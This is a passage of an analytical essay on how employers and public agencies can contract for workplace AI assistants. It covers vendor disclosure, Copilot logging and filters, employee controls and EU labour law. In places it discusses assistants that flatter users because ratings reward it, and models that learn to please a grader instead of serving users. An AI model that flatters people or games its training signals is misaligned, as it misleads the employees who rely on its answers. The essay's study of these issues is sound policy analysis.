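The same model explains sycophancy, because raters who cannot reliably tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake give too much weight to pleasing the user. Wang and Huang also expected the problem to worsen as assistants gain tools, such as access to mail and calendars. Any two tools can go wrong in combination, and going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, so testing has to grow much faster than the product. Their proof assumes that effort on one quality does nothing for the others, so the same objection applies to it as to the worked example.

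The theory does leave buyers one option. Holmström and Milgrom noted that an employer who cannot measure the work it wants can restrict the activities that compete with it. A buyer who cannot pay for candour could similarly forbid practices that undermine it, such as undisclosed promotion of the vendor's own products, though it would still have to detect violations.

### Public buyers as regulators

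Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, doubts that public buyers can do this at all. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he called the British policy of leaving the matter to buyers a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a plausible and confident answer that is wrong.

Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges*, illustrated the difficulty with accuracy, which everyone agrees public bodies should expect of their systems. No legislator could sensibly demand 90% accuracy for every use, because errors matter more in some uses than in others and greater accuracy may reduce transparency or fairness. The buyer therefore has to decide what level to require, over what period to measure it, how many faulty answers in a row to tolerate and what the vendor must do about them. These questions come up again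 after the contract begins, so the buyer in effect becomes a regulator and has to keep revising its rules.

Vendors usually know far more about the technology than buyers and often have more economic power, so they can influence the requirements and the methods of measurement. Much of the monitoring is also self-assessment by vendors. When a contract refers instead to technical standards or the "state of the art", industry has shaped those too.

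The legal scholar Orla Lynskey, reviewing the article for the journal Jotwell, picked out two assumptions that Sanchez-Graells rejects. The first is that the public buyer makes the rules and the vendor follows them. In practice, the vendor turns vague requirements into technical measures, and where no standard exists it can follow its own preferences. The second is that a purchasing office can restrain both the company that sells the system and the department that wants it. Purchasing offices normally serve such departments, and after the sale the department using the system usually enforces the contract. That department may accept lower accuracy to meet its own targets.

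Sanchez-Graells would have an independent authority set mandatory requirements and authorize systems before public bodies use them. In a University of Bristol announcement of his book on the subject, he called it "fanciful" to hope that public buying power will rein in the largest technology companies. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) reached a similar view of military purchases, where remedies tend to arrive after the disputed use.

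This argument is somewhat weaker for workplace assistants, because employees use them every day and will notice some of their faults, though flattery and hidden favouritism are among the hardest to notice. Sanchez-Graells was mainly concerned with systems that harm citizens, who are outside the organization and do not see the errors. His remedy would also not cover private employers, who would need a regulator with broader powers.

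M-26-04, the main American memorandum on language models, has some of the weaknesses that he described. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticized it in March for letting vendors evaluate themselves. It accepts summary documents that often include the vendor's own scores on standard tests. Companies can tune their models to popular tests, some of which the industry designed. An earlier White House memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, requires independent evaluation, but M-26-04 does not mention it. Hickok described the two memoranda as complementary, so an agency could presumably still insist on the earlier requirement.

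M-26-04 also sets no minimum level of detail for the documents, which belong to the basic tier of its disclosure requirements. Hickok cited xAI, which acknowledged sycophancy and political bias in its published document for Grok 4 but gave no meaningful detail on what it was doing about them. Users' complaints mostly go only to the vendor, so the agency may never learn that many employees have reported the same fault. Agencies also need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the large developers already had contracts when the memorandum appeared.

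### What buyers in seven cities experienced

The best evidence on how far these problems occur in practice comes from the interview study by Johnson and colleagues. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees from seven cities for 60 to 90 minutes each, and compared the answers with the cities' purchasing documents where they could get them. Most of the employees worked in technology or innovation departments. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves.

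In a standard purchase, a city publishes a request for proposals, scores the bids and negotiates a contract. Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI reached the cities by other routes, basing this on what employees told them rather than on a count of purchases. Staff signed up for free services or paid for cheap subscriptions with a government purchasing card. Companies and universities donated systems. Cities also "piggybacked" on contracts that another government had already signed, often without reopening the terms. In such cases, even a city that had prepared excellent AI clauses had no occasion to use them, and for the cheapest tools it accepted the vendor's terms of use.

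When cities did negotiate, it did not always go well. They had to sign before they could try systems that vendors kept behind a paywall, and after problems appeared, three employees regretted terms they had agreed to. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. Jennifer, an employee (all names are pseudonyms), said her department asked vendors for performance statistics but did not know what counted as a good result.

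Some vendors were helpful. One that sold autonomous drones disclosed where its technology was inaccurate, and the city kept the drones out of those places. But the researchers heard many more accounts of vendors that refused basic requests, often claiming the information was their intellectual property. Vendors would not say whether their training data included copyrighted material or whether they would train their models on the city's data. They declined to break down accuracy by demographic group, and some would not complete the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet.

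The findings on existing software are the most relevant to workplace assistants. Vendors added AI features to products that cities already depended on, under contracts signed before the features existed. Six of the 19 employees described difficulty switching off such features, including productivity tools within office software. Some vendors refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but an organization would find it much harder to give up the system that runs its mail and documents, and having already bought that system, it has little left to bargain with.

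It was often unclear who should check the systems afterwards. The vendor of a gunshot detection system gave one city neither performance results nor advice on how to assess it, so the staff devised their own measures. Some employees welcomed such work as a safeguard against selective reporting. Seven interviewees thought the vendor should do the monitoring, which would mean the self-assessment that Sanchez-Graells and Hickok object to.

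In one city, by contrast, an official called Rebecca worked under a city council policy that required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, that answer was unacceptable under the policy, and she turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers had no power over the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

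The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, overrepresented larger cities, and did not interview vendors. They also studied the cities at an early stage, finishing the interviews only three months after the GovAI Coalition released its first templates. The study is therefore good evidence of how purchases go wrong, but it cannot establish how often they do, and some of the cities have probably improved since.

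### Pooled buying and mandatory reviews

Defenders of procurement can accept most of these findings and reply that Rebecca's city had solved part of the problem. To refuse, she needed a rule that the vendor had to answer and the authority to stop the purchase if it did not, but no unusual technical knowledge. The council's policy also gave her authority from outside the department that wanted the product, which partly answers Sanchez-Graells's objection that purchasing offices serve such departments. A private employer could do something similar by having its reviewers report to someone other than the manager who requested the assistant.

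Reviews can also cover tools acquired without negotiation. Three of the seven cities had set up AI reviews separate from the formal purchasing process to cover free and cheap products as well. One of them built its review into the purchasing system that handled all its software requests. Kim and Kesari described how San José sorts requests by risk. Its Digital Privacy Office, which has no dedicated budget line, approves low-risk systems quickly. For high-risk systems, it carries out an impact assessment and requires the vendor to complete a FactSheet, which security and privacy staff then examine. But a workplace assistant might well count as low-risk in such a scheme, and a quick approval would not reveal whom it serves.

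Pooled buying addresses the lack of skill and bargaining power. A small city cannot employ someone to interpret every statistic a vendor sends, but several hundred agencies could pay for that work once and share the results. They could also pay for many more paired tests than one buyer could, and change them regularly so that vendors would gain less from training on the questions. However, any omission in a pooled contract would affect every agency using it.

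The shorter contracts Kim and Kesari prefer would help with gaps that nobody foresaw. Economists have long observed that parties may leave a contract incomplete on purpose and renegotiate when they know more. A buyer could use fixed revision points to add a clause on a fault its staff had discovered. Candour would still be hard to measure, so the buyer would need to make sure its renewal test did not reward accuracy alone.

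A review that begins with a purchase request will miss features added later through software updates. To cover these, a contract could require every new AI feature to stay off until the buyer's reviewers approve it. The vendors in the seven-city study that refused to let customers opt out would presumably resist such a clause, and a buyer would have the best chance of getting it before its staff came to depend on the software.

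## The view that the employer is the wrong party to protect the user

The arguments so far are based on the premise that a stronger buyer is good for the user, which is true where the vendor's interests are the problem. But an employer can use the same bargaining power to obtain records of what its staff ask or to steer the answers they get. A contract that makes the assistant more obedient to the buyer could then leave the employee worse off.

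Vendors have a reason to go along with employers, who are their customers. According to a study by the Austrian research institute Cracked Labs, Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Field Service uses AI to single out workers and monitor their performance closely (reported in Roscoe, 2024, *How a Microsoft App is Powering Employee Surveillance*). Microsoft's *Workforce Insights Agent* (2026) describes a Copilot tool, still in development in July, that would show managers their teams' composition, skills and flexible work patterns.

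Neither product reads what staff type to an assistant. The Copilot Dashboard, a set of reports for employers, comes closer: it now sorts prompts by intent and tracks users' satisfaction, according to Collab365's *Microsoft blocks sensitive Copilot prompts to stop accidental data leaks*. Microsoft describes the reports as organization-wide, which is much less intrusive than reading one person's questions, but a large customer could ask for more detail.

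### One agent, several principals

Economists study this kind of problem as common agency, in which several principals, the parties an agent acts for, want different things from the same agent and each offers its own reward. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set out the theory formally in 1986. An insurance broker, for example, may earn commissions from several insurers while advising customers who don't pay the broker directly. Holmström and Milgrom's model instead has one principal who wants several things, such as accuracy and candour.

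The agent responds to the combined rewards its principals offer, so the outcome depends on which of them can offer a reward. A principal with nothing to offer gets what it wants only if a paying principal wants the same thing. Even principals that agree may get too little of what they want, because each benefits from the other's spending and so has less reason to spend its own money.

A workplace assistant has three principals: the vendor, the employer and the employee. Only the employee neither pays nor signs the contract, and the employee may not be free to refuse the product. Rewards influence the companies that train and configure the assistant, not the software itself.

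### A question about a grievance

Suppose a manager has refused an employee's last three leave requests, all since the employee complained about unpaid overtime. The employee asks the assistant whether this is retaliation and how to file a grievance.

The vendor wants a pleasant answer that brings the employee back, and wants the assistant to remember the details so that later answers feel more personal. The employer wants the assistant to explain the internal procedure without suggesting that the company has broken the law, and wants a record it can search if the dispute reaches court. The employee wants a frank assessment that mentions unions, outside advisers and legal deadlines, and doesn't want the manager's department to read the conversation.

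The table gives each party invented points for three ways of handling the question.

| Handling of the answer and the record | Vendor | Employer | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly general answer; details stored in memory | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Referral to the HR department only; record the employer can search | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Full advice, including outside help; record only the employee can open | 1 | 2 | 4 |

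Assume that the option with the most points wins, counting only the parties with influence. If the vendor decides alone, it chooses the first option. If the employer gains bargaining power, the vendor's and employer's combined points are 5, 6 and 3, so the second option wins and the employee gets 0 points instead of 1. If the employee's points also count, the totals are 6, 6 and 7, so the third option wins.

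If an employee asked the assistant which survey tool to buy, the employer and employee would want the same answer, and the employer's influence over the assistant would help them both. The objection therefore applies mainly where the employer has its own stake in the answer or in the record of the conversation.

Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps a record similar to the one in the second row. According to Microsoft's security documentation, Copilot stores prompts and answers in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, which compliance administrators can search with the tools they use to find evidence for legal disputes. Audit logs can last 180 days or a year, depending on the licence, and employers can extend this to ten years.

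The employer can also affect whether the employee gets an answer. Microsoft (2025) announced a control that stops Copilot from answering prompts that contain sensitive data. Depending on how the employer defines sensitive data, an employee who mentions a medical condition in a grievance might get no reply.

### Loyalty when somebody else pays

In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) proposed calling an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes any remaining ones transparent, and gives priority to the user's interests. They modeled this standard on the duty that doctors and lawyers owe their clients.

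They also listed criteria for a loyal assistant. Users or auditors should be able to see its goals, and users should preferably be able to adjust them. It should explain decisions it makes independently and, where appropriate, warn the user when an action puts their privacy at risk. By that last criterion, a loyal assistant would tell the employee, before they describe the manager's conduct, that the employer can search the conversation.

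An assistant that is loyal in this sense could still harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discussed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user has accidentally scheduled an anniversary dinner with his wife and a dinner with a visiting secretary-general for the same evening. The assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues replied that an advanced assistant could let users choose how much weight to give other people's interests, above a required minimum. At work, such a minimum could stop the assistant from helping an employee invent evidence against a manager.

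Aguirre and colleagues' proposal concerned consumers, and one of its remedies fails in an office. They argued that a provider's revenue should depend on whether people use the assistant, not on what it does, and they suggested subscriptions as one way to achieve this. An employer's subscription meets that test, but the subscriber is no longer the user. Aguirre and colleagues also acknowledged that a system could be loyal to a corporation instead of a person, so a vendor could honestly describe an assistant as loyal even if it reported everything to management.

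They also thought that contractual promises of loyalty were unlikely to work well unless the law specifically required them. Such promises set subjective standards that are hard to define and that opportunistic litigants could abuse. This is a serious problem for a promise to act in the employee's "best interest", but much less serious for a promise about records, because whether a manager opened a conversation is a matter of fact.

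### Microsoft's Workplace Harms filter

Copilot already has one protection that restrains managers and colleagues, which grew partly out of talks with works councils, the bodies that represent employees within companies in many European countries. Microsoft (2024) described how its own German works council at first resisted Copilot because some answers could amount to evaluating individual employees, or draw conclusions about them without supporting data. For example, someone might ask Copilot to summarize a meeting and rank the employees' performance in it. Microsoft's engineers discussed possible changes with the councils directly.

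Microsoft first gave administrators of Teams, its meeting and chat program, a setting to restrict Copilot's "inferences or evaluations about people or groups", according to the announcement quoted in MSPoweruser's *Copilot in Teams to get new policy*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026) reports that the setting arrived in December 2024 and applied only to groups that an administrator selected. If someone in such a group asked who had made the most positive contribution to a meeting, Copilot would not answer. In March 2026 Microsoft extended the block to all users and removed the interface for configuring it.

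The Workplace Harms filter has a similar aim. Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, wrote that it helps prevent AI models from drawing conclusions or making judgments about employees based on workplace communications. Kimmijser leads Microsoft's public sector business in the Netherlands. Buyers there have examined Copilot through a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the risk analysis that European law requires before risky processing of personal data.

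Those buyers found the filter hard to judge. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) summarizes an assessment for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch schools and research institutions. The assessment left two risks at medium, one of them inaccurate or incomplete personal data in answers, partly because of a lack of information about Copilot's filters and a lack of options to disable or adjust them. PPC Land (2025) reported that Microsoft had published only four sentences on the purpose of the Workplace Harms filter. The assessors could not tell whether these sentences replaced an earlier commitment to document what the filter counts as harmful and how it rates the severity of each kind of harm. SURF asked institutions to pass on complaints about incorrect filtering. According to Kimmijser, the follow-up assessment of May 2026 still rated accuracy a medium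 risk.

A switch for the Workplace Harms filter would help an institution correct bad filtering, but an employer could also use it to remove the protection. Microsoft gives buyers more control over its separate filter for violent and other harmful content. According to Microsoft's guide to that filter, an administrator can let selected staff, such as investigators, turn it off for a single conversation. For the Workplace Harms filter, it would be safer to publish the definitions and require the works council's consent to any change than to give the administrator sole control of a switch.

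The filter has two other limits. It restricts Copilot's answers but not access to the records, so an administrator can still search an employee's prompts and draw conclusions from them. It may also obstruct the employee in the grievance example, who asks whether a manager's messages amount to bullying. That question calls for a judgment about the manager, who is also an employee, based on workplace communications, which the filter is meant to prevent.

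### Controls for the employee

The most direct answer to the objection is to give employees their own controls. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a useful test case for how far current products do this, because its controls are well documented and, according to Kimmijser, it was the only AI product in the Netherlands with a full DPIA as of May 2026.

Employees first need to know what the product logs and who can read it. A Microsoft help page tells users of Copilot Chat that their IT administrator can view logged information with search and audit tools. This general warning tells them that someone could look but not whether anyone has, or whether the manager's own department has access. (What the log itself must contain is a separate question.)

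Employees have the most control over memory. When Microsoft announced the feature in 2025, it said users would be able to view, manage, disable or clear it at any time, according to Planet's *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Updates* (2025). Microsoft's *Enhanced M365 Copilot Memory* (2026) describes a version planned for July 2026 that would draw on more of a person's work activity, with updated settings for viewing what Copilot remembers. However, memory affects how the assistant answers later questions, and clearing it does not necessarily delete the logged conversation. Employees could easily confuse memory with the conversation log.

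A visible sign could show users when an employer's instruction has shaped an answer. According to Microsoft's application card, a public description of how Copilot works, hidden instructions guide the model, and filters can withhold an answer or divert the user to another topic. Copilot tells users they are dealing with AI and, where possible, cites the business documents behind an answer. Neither disclosure would reveal an instruction to refer every grievance to HR. Aguirre and colleagues warned that people dismiss notices that appear everywhere, as they do with data protection banners. The sign should therefore appear only when an instruction has removed or redirected something important.

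Control over export and deletion is split between the employee and the administrator. According to an older Microsoft privacy guide, users can delete their Copilot history through their account page, while administrators can search the stored conversations and decide how long to keep them. An employee can't assume, then, that deleting the history also removes the employer's copy. Microsoft keeps some pseudonymized usage data for up to 18 months, and PPC Land reported that customers can shorten this only by deleting the user's account or giving up Microsoft 365.

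An employee with a grievance may need to export the conversation more than delete it, because losing the job will probably mean losing the account too. European law lets people demand a copy of their personal data, and Microsoft promised the Dutch government a guide to reading the files such requests produce. The right to delete should have limits, because the employer may have to preserve evidence and a harasser could use the right to destroy it.

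Employees can complain to Microsoft by pressing a thumbs-down button and adding comments. Microsoft uses the feedback to improve its products, but the employer's administrators can also review it. An employee who used the button to object to the employer's own instructions would therefore be telling the employer. SURF's request for copies of complaints is a better model because it involves an organization outside the workplace.

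The last control bans profiling staff from their prompts. The Workplace Harms filter provides part of this protection, but employers also receive data about individuals. CloudScout's *2025 CW 37 Microsoft 365 Roadmap changes* (2025) lists each user's last Copilot activity among the planned usage data. It also says that Microsoft's Insider Risk Management, a product for enforcing an organization's internal policies, replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default.

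Some buyers have themselves ruled out using AI assistants for profiling. Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a data protection impact assessment by two Danish government agencies, lists the misuse of Copilot to profile users or other people among its eleven risks and excludes profiling from the uses it covers. Statens It provides IT to about 42,000 people in government and education. Under the assessment, staff may ask Copilot for general guidance on matters such as holiday rules and collective agreements, but not as part of a personnel case. A conversation about a grievance might move from general guidance to a personnel case within a few messages.

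| Control | Who has it in Copilot | Possible contract wording |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of logging | The user gets a general warning; the administrator can view the records | The product must show users which roles can open their conversations and tell them when someone does, unless the law forbids it |
| Memory | The user | The administrator may not turn memory back on for a user who has turned it off |
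| Sign of employer instructions | Neither, in the documented notices | The product must mark answers that an employer's instruction has redirected or cut short |
| Export and deletion | The user can delete the history; the administrator controls retention | Users may download their conversations at any time and for 30 days after leaving the job |
| Complaints | The user can send them; the administrator can read them | Complaints about the employer's instructions must go to an employee representative or the data protection officer |
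| Bar on profiling | Neither; Microsoft sets the filter | Neither party may use prompts to rank staff or infer their personal traits |

### Labour law behind the contract

Employees ordinarily cannot enforce the procurement terms that protect them, and the employer and vendor can agree to drop those terms. Labour law can solve this problem in some countries. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply the rule to any technology capable of such monitoring. If the employer and council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A works agreement between them binds the employer directly, so employees can rely on it without being parties to the software contract.

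Councils may be weaker elsewhere. French employers must consult the council about new technology, but the council cannot normally veto it. In general advice to other companies, Microsoft noted that obligations vary by country and that councils often take an interest in tools that could monitor staff. European data protection law also allows collective agreements to set more specific rules for employees' data. A union could therefore negotiate the ban on profiling for a whole industry, including workplaces without a council.

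Microsoft's own works councils attached conditions to Copilot but did not block it, and the company says this arrangement let it introduce the product quickly. The German council agreed to a period of "tolerance", during which staff could use Copilot under restrictions while the council reviewed it. The French councils nominated members to a technology committee that met weekly and tested new tools, and they approved Copilot's continued use in February 2024. The Dutch council was the last to agree. These details come from Microsoft's own account, which also advises customers on introducing the product. Microsoft is also unusual in being both the employer and the vendor, so its councils could take objections straight to the engineers, whereas a bank's council can negotiate only with the bank.

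The bank's contract can partly compensate for this difference. It could require the vendor to answer the council's questions and provide a test version, and let the bank cancel without penalty if the council refuses consent. The council could also join the bank's reviewers in approving new features that record or analyse employees' behaviour.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns. The ban would not cover inferring from the wording of a prompt that an employee is angry, so a contract would need a clause of its own to prevent this.

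The Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is intended for monitoring and evaluating workers, or for decisions about promotion and dismissal. An employer that repurposes a drafting assistant to evaluate staff may take on the legal duties of a provider, meaning a company that puts a high-risk system on the market. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a buyer can write the same duties into its contract. The Act leaves countries free to adopt laws or allow collective agreements that protect workers better.

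### What the employer gains from trust

Employers have their own reasons to accept such limits. Aguirre and colleagues argued that people share more with an assistant they trust, which lets it help them better. Avanade's *Human-centric AI* (2025) similarly says that the success of workplace AI depends largely on employees' trust. Avanade is a consultancy that sells such projects, so this is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. An employee who suspects that managers read the prompts will leave out awkward facts, or use a private chatbot that the employer can't control. Microsoft came to describe works councils as "competitive advantages" because objections from its own staff often anticipate those of customers.

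In the grievance example, suppose half the employees stopped asking the assistant about grievances once they learned that the employer could search the record. The second option's combined value to the vendor and employer would fall from 6 points to 3, equal to that of the private option. The vendor's preferred option would rank first with 5. The private option would come out ahead only if greater trust were worth more than 2 extra points to the employer, for instance because staff used the assistant more openly for other work.

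This reasoning depends on employees knowing that they are monitored. An employer that monitors prompts secretly keeps their trust until someone finds out, so it has little reason of its own to tell them. The incentive is also weak when employees have to use the assistant for their jobs, because they cannot respond to monitoring by using it less.

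## Whether a vendor can be made to disclose what the assistant is optimized for

Settings and notices for employees are added after a model is trained, and they cannot show what the training rewarded. Only the vendor or the developer knows that. Before requiring disclosure in a contract, a buyer has to decide what to ask for, because "What is the assistant optimized for?" has several true answers that can conflict.

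### Stated, trained and learned objectives

The stated objective is what the company says the assistant should do. Some developers publish it at length, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. The system prompt also states objectives, but for a particular product, and the vendor may keep it private. A buyer can read a published specification without a contract, but a contract is useful for obtaining the system prompt and for holding the vendor accountable if the product departs from the specification.

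The trained objective is whatever earned a high score during training. The score can come from people's ratings of answers, from records of use (such as whether people came back the next day), or from graders, which are programs or other models that mark answers automatically. A company may also test several versions of the assistant and release the one that does best on some measure. That measure then shapes the assistant even if it is never used in training.

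A buyer learns little from a list of these signals without also knowing how much each one counts. Suppose an employee asks whether a weak report is ready to send, and the model could give a frank answer or a flattering one. The table shows invented scores out of ten for each answer.

| Signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grader for accuracy | 9 | 6 |
| User's rating | 5 | 9 |
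| User's return to the product | 6 | 8 |
| Total if the signals count for 80%, 20% and 0% | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Total if the signals count for 40%, 40% and 20% | 6.8 | 7.6 |

Training favours the frank answer under the first set of weights and the flattering one under the second. Both developers could truthfully tell a buyer that they use an accuracy grader and user ratings, and could publish a specification that calls for honesty.

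The learned objective is what the model actually pursues in new situations. It can differ from the trained objective because training only selects behaviour that scores well, and different tendencies can produce the same behaviour. If a grader catches every wrong figure, a model that tends towards accuracy and one that tends towards pleasing the grader will give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers will differ only when the grader can be fooled, or when a model has reason to treat the grader's preferences as different from the user's.

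A developer could test for this difference by teaching a model that its grader and its users prefer different things, then observing whose preference it follows. If it followed the grader's, that would be evidence that it had learned to pursue the score, whatever the specification said.

A vendor can therefore disclose its specification and describe its training signals, but it cannot disclose the learned objective because it doesn't know it for certain. It can only supply evidence from tests. If a clause simply demanded "the goal of the model", the vendor would probably provide the specification.

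### The two tiers of M-26-04

M-26-04 requires federal agencies to request four items of information from every vendor and allows them to request more at an enhanced level. Only one of the four required items is likely to reveal anything about what the assistant is optimized for.

The acceptable use policy mostly covers the customer's conduct, separating appropriate uses of the product from inappropriate ones. The end user resources and the feedback mechanism help staff use the product and report faults. The remaining item is the model, system or data card, which often summarizes the training process, the known risks and the model's scores on standard tests. Vought noted that vendors seldom produce all three kinds of card. Developers write these cards for the general public, so an agency that requests only the minimum may learn little beyond what is on the developer's website.

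The questions that matter most for a workplace assistant are in the enhanced tier.

| Optional item | What it could reveal about objectives |
|---|---|
| Training steps that affect factual accuracy | Part of the trained objective, though not necessarily the use of ratings or usage as rewards |
| System prompts, particularly on incomplete, contradictory or disputed information | The vendor's standing instructions |
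| Types of output that filters restrict | Subjects on which an employee will get no answer or an altered one |
| Red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke biased answers | How hard the vendor has looked for faults |
| Training outside the United States, and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators | Influence from other governments, but not commercial aims |
| Results and methods of the vendor's bias tests | Some evidence of the learned objective |
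| Test scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on clear and ambiguous questions | Further evidence of the same kind, also from the vendor |
| The buyer's own controls, such as added instructions, tools for comparing outputs and citation of sources | Nothing about the vendor's aims, but a means of noticing their effects |
| Changes by a vendor that did not develop the model, such as fine-tuning, filters or its own system prompt | The point at which a reseller's interests could enter |

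Vought also told agencies that additional requests should focus on actions "directly relevant" to the memorandum's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An agency asking whether the developer rewarded frequent use could argue that such rewards encourage the assistant to tell users pleasing falsehoods. It would have more trouble justifying a question about product recommendations, since an assistant can steer people towards its maker's software without saying anything false.

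A footnote in M-26-04 suggests that agencies might want additional documentation for models that face the public, so an internal tool, such as a drafting assistant for staff, may easily end up with the minimum. However, M-26-04 does require agencies to request information about a model's development and operation even when it arrives inside another software product, as many workplace assistants do. Agencies should also consider requiring new disclosures when the vendor adds features. They may use the answers to compare bids if the solicitation lists this as a criterion, which gives vendors a commercial reason to answer fully.

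M-26-04 is stricter with agencies that build a model themselves. Their documentation should at least explain how they pre-trained and trained it. An agency that buys a model can accept whatever summary the card contains, even though it needs the explanation more because it had no part in the training.

Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. An ordinary buyer loses little by following this advice, because nobody can identify a model's goal by reading its weights, and few purchasing offices could run the experiments that specialists use to study them. A buyer needs a description of the rewards and instructions, which is far shorter, and Vought did not tell agencies to avoid asking for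 that.

### GSA's request for known biases

The first version of the GSA clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contains the most direct requirement to disclose hidden interests in any of the American texts. This version, which GSA circulated in March, would have required contractors, on request, to document known biases, "including commercial, political, or personal considerations, advertising, endorsements, or fraudulent/corrupt interests". That wording would clearly cover a system prompt that favoured the vendor's survey tool, whether or not the resulting recommendations were accurate.

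The same paragraph listed other useful documents, including those on the system's decision-making processes, logic and operational parameters, its limitations, and the methods the contractor used to test for bias. Under a separate paragraph, a system that worked through intermediate steps to produce an answer had to summarize them, link to the sources it retrieved, and give a rationale for its choice of model. The rationale is useful because some products send each question to one of several models, and an employee has no other way of finding out that a question went to a cheaper model to save the vendor money.

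The draft's wording had weaknesses, though. Contractors had to provide only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a company that had never written down its commercial biases had nothing to provide. The bias also had to be "known", which gave vendors some reason not to look for it. Unless the contracting officer asked sooner, contractors could take up to 30 days after the award to name the AI systems they would use, and by then the agency would have lost most of its bargaining power.

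GSA announced the final version on 28 September 2026, as Inside Government Contracts reported. It suits workplace assistants better in one respect, because it expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must provide guidance and documentation where compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed. They must also be able to show compliance through their subcontracts, signed statements from subcontractors, and records of their own checks.

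It is unclear whether the October changes kept the request to disclose known commercial biases. Will's account of the changes does not mention it, and GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison. The duty to report changes that materially increase bias was kept, but a vendor whose assistant favoured its own products from the first day would have no change to report. A buyer that wants the March wording would do best to copy it into its own contract.

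The US Department of Energy put M-26-04 into effect in May 2026 with a standard clause covering questions that M-26-04 leaves to each agency's judgment. If the government asks, contractors must provide information "sufficient to describe" the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. A contractor that adapts another company's model must disclose the nature of its changes and how it expects them to affect behaviour and bias. The clause also binds subcontractors at every tier.

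A description can omit important parts of the prompt's text. For example, a vendor could describe a prompt as "guidance on recommending suitable tools" without disclosing which tools it recommends. The letter that introduced the clause also mentions a possible exemption for common commercial products in which AI is a minor element, such as the Microsoft Office suite. Copilot works inside that suite, so a contracting officer would have to decide whether buying Copilot counts as buying AI or buying Office.

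None of these texts plainly requires a vendor to reveal which signals it used as rewards. M-26-04 comes closest with an optional question about training steps that affect accuracy, but a vendor could answer it in full without mentioning that it also trained on usage.

### What vendors write when asked

Kuehnert and colleagues examined what vendors disclose when a buyer asks. They collected the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the GovAI Coalition by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions, which vendors answer in free text. Two of the researchers scored the answers from one to three using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and settled disagreements by discussion.

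Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 received the top score for describing its uses and limits. They did much worse at explaining how they built it. 22 received the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods" or "tens of thousands of images". Another ten named the type of data but rarely said where it came from or whom it represented. The remaining seven gave substantive answers.

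Twenty-one of the 39 reported no performance results. Eighteen of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Some of the vendors that did give numbers didn't say what they had tested the system on. One, for example, claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". None used a publicly available dataset, so no agency could repeat a test or compare two products on the same questions.

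The interviews help explain these answers. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and several vendors treated the form as advertising. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Another, asked about performance, reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which doesn't show whether the reports were accurate. Vendors were also concerned about legal risks and competitors. The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete, so an answer can pass without giving useful information.

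Agencies contributed to the problem too. One public employee did not want technical detail and cared only about how the product met the agency's needs. Others wanted to know about training data, but vendors and agencies alike acknowledged that many public bodies could not interpret a highly technical answer.

The study is limited evidence about workplace assistants. None of the nine vendor interviewees worked for an organization of more than 200 people, and many of the products did specialized municipal work, such as reviewing permits. Microsoft or OpenAI could write much better answers if they chose to. The FactSheets were also voluntary and mostly unconnected to any particular sale, and a vendor might answer more carefully if it could lose a contract over a false statement. Still, vendors that say so little about their data when asked directly on a form are unlikely to volunteer a description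 of the rewards used in training.

Kuehnert and colleagues regard the form as the start of a conversation, and did not conclude that buyers should abandon it. One agency employee described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. Another vendor wrote that it controlled bias through mandatory human review, which at least lets an agency ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. This approach works for a city that talks to its vendors regularly, but it is much less practical for an employer with 300 licences for a product that millions of people use.

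### A model disclosure clause

The open text box is probably the easiest fault to correct. A vendor can fill it with praise for its own values, which is harder to do when the only possible answers are yes, no and unknown. The clause below uses closed questions about what the assistant was trained to optimize, and the rest borrows from the GSA and Energy Department wording.

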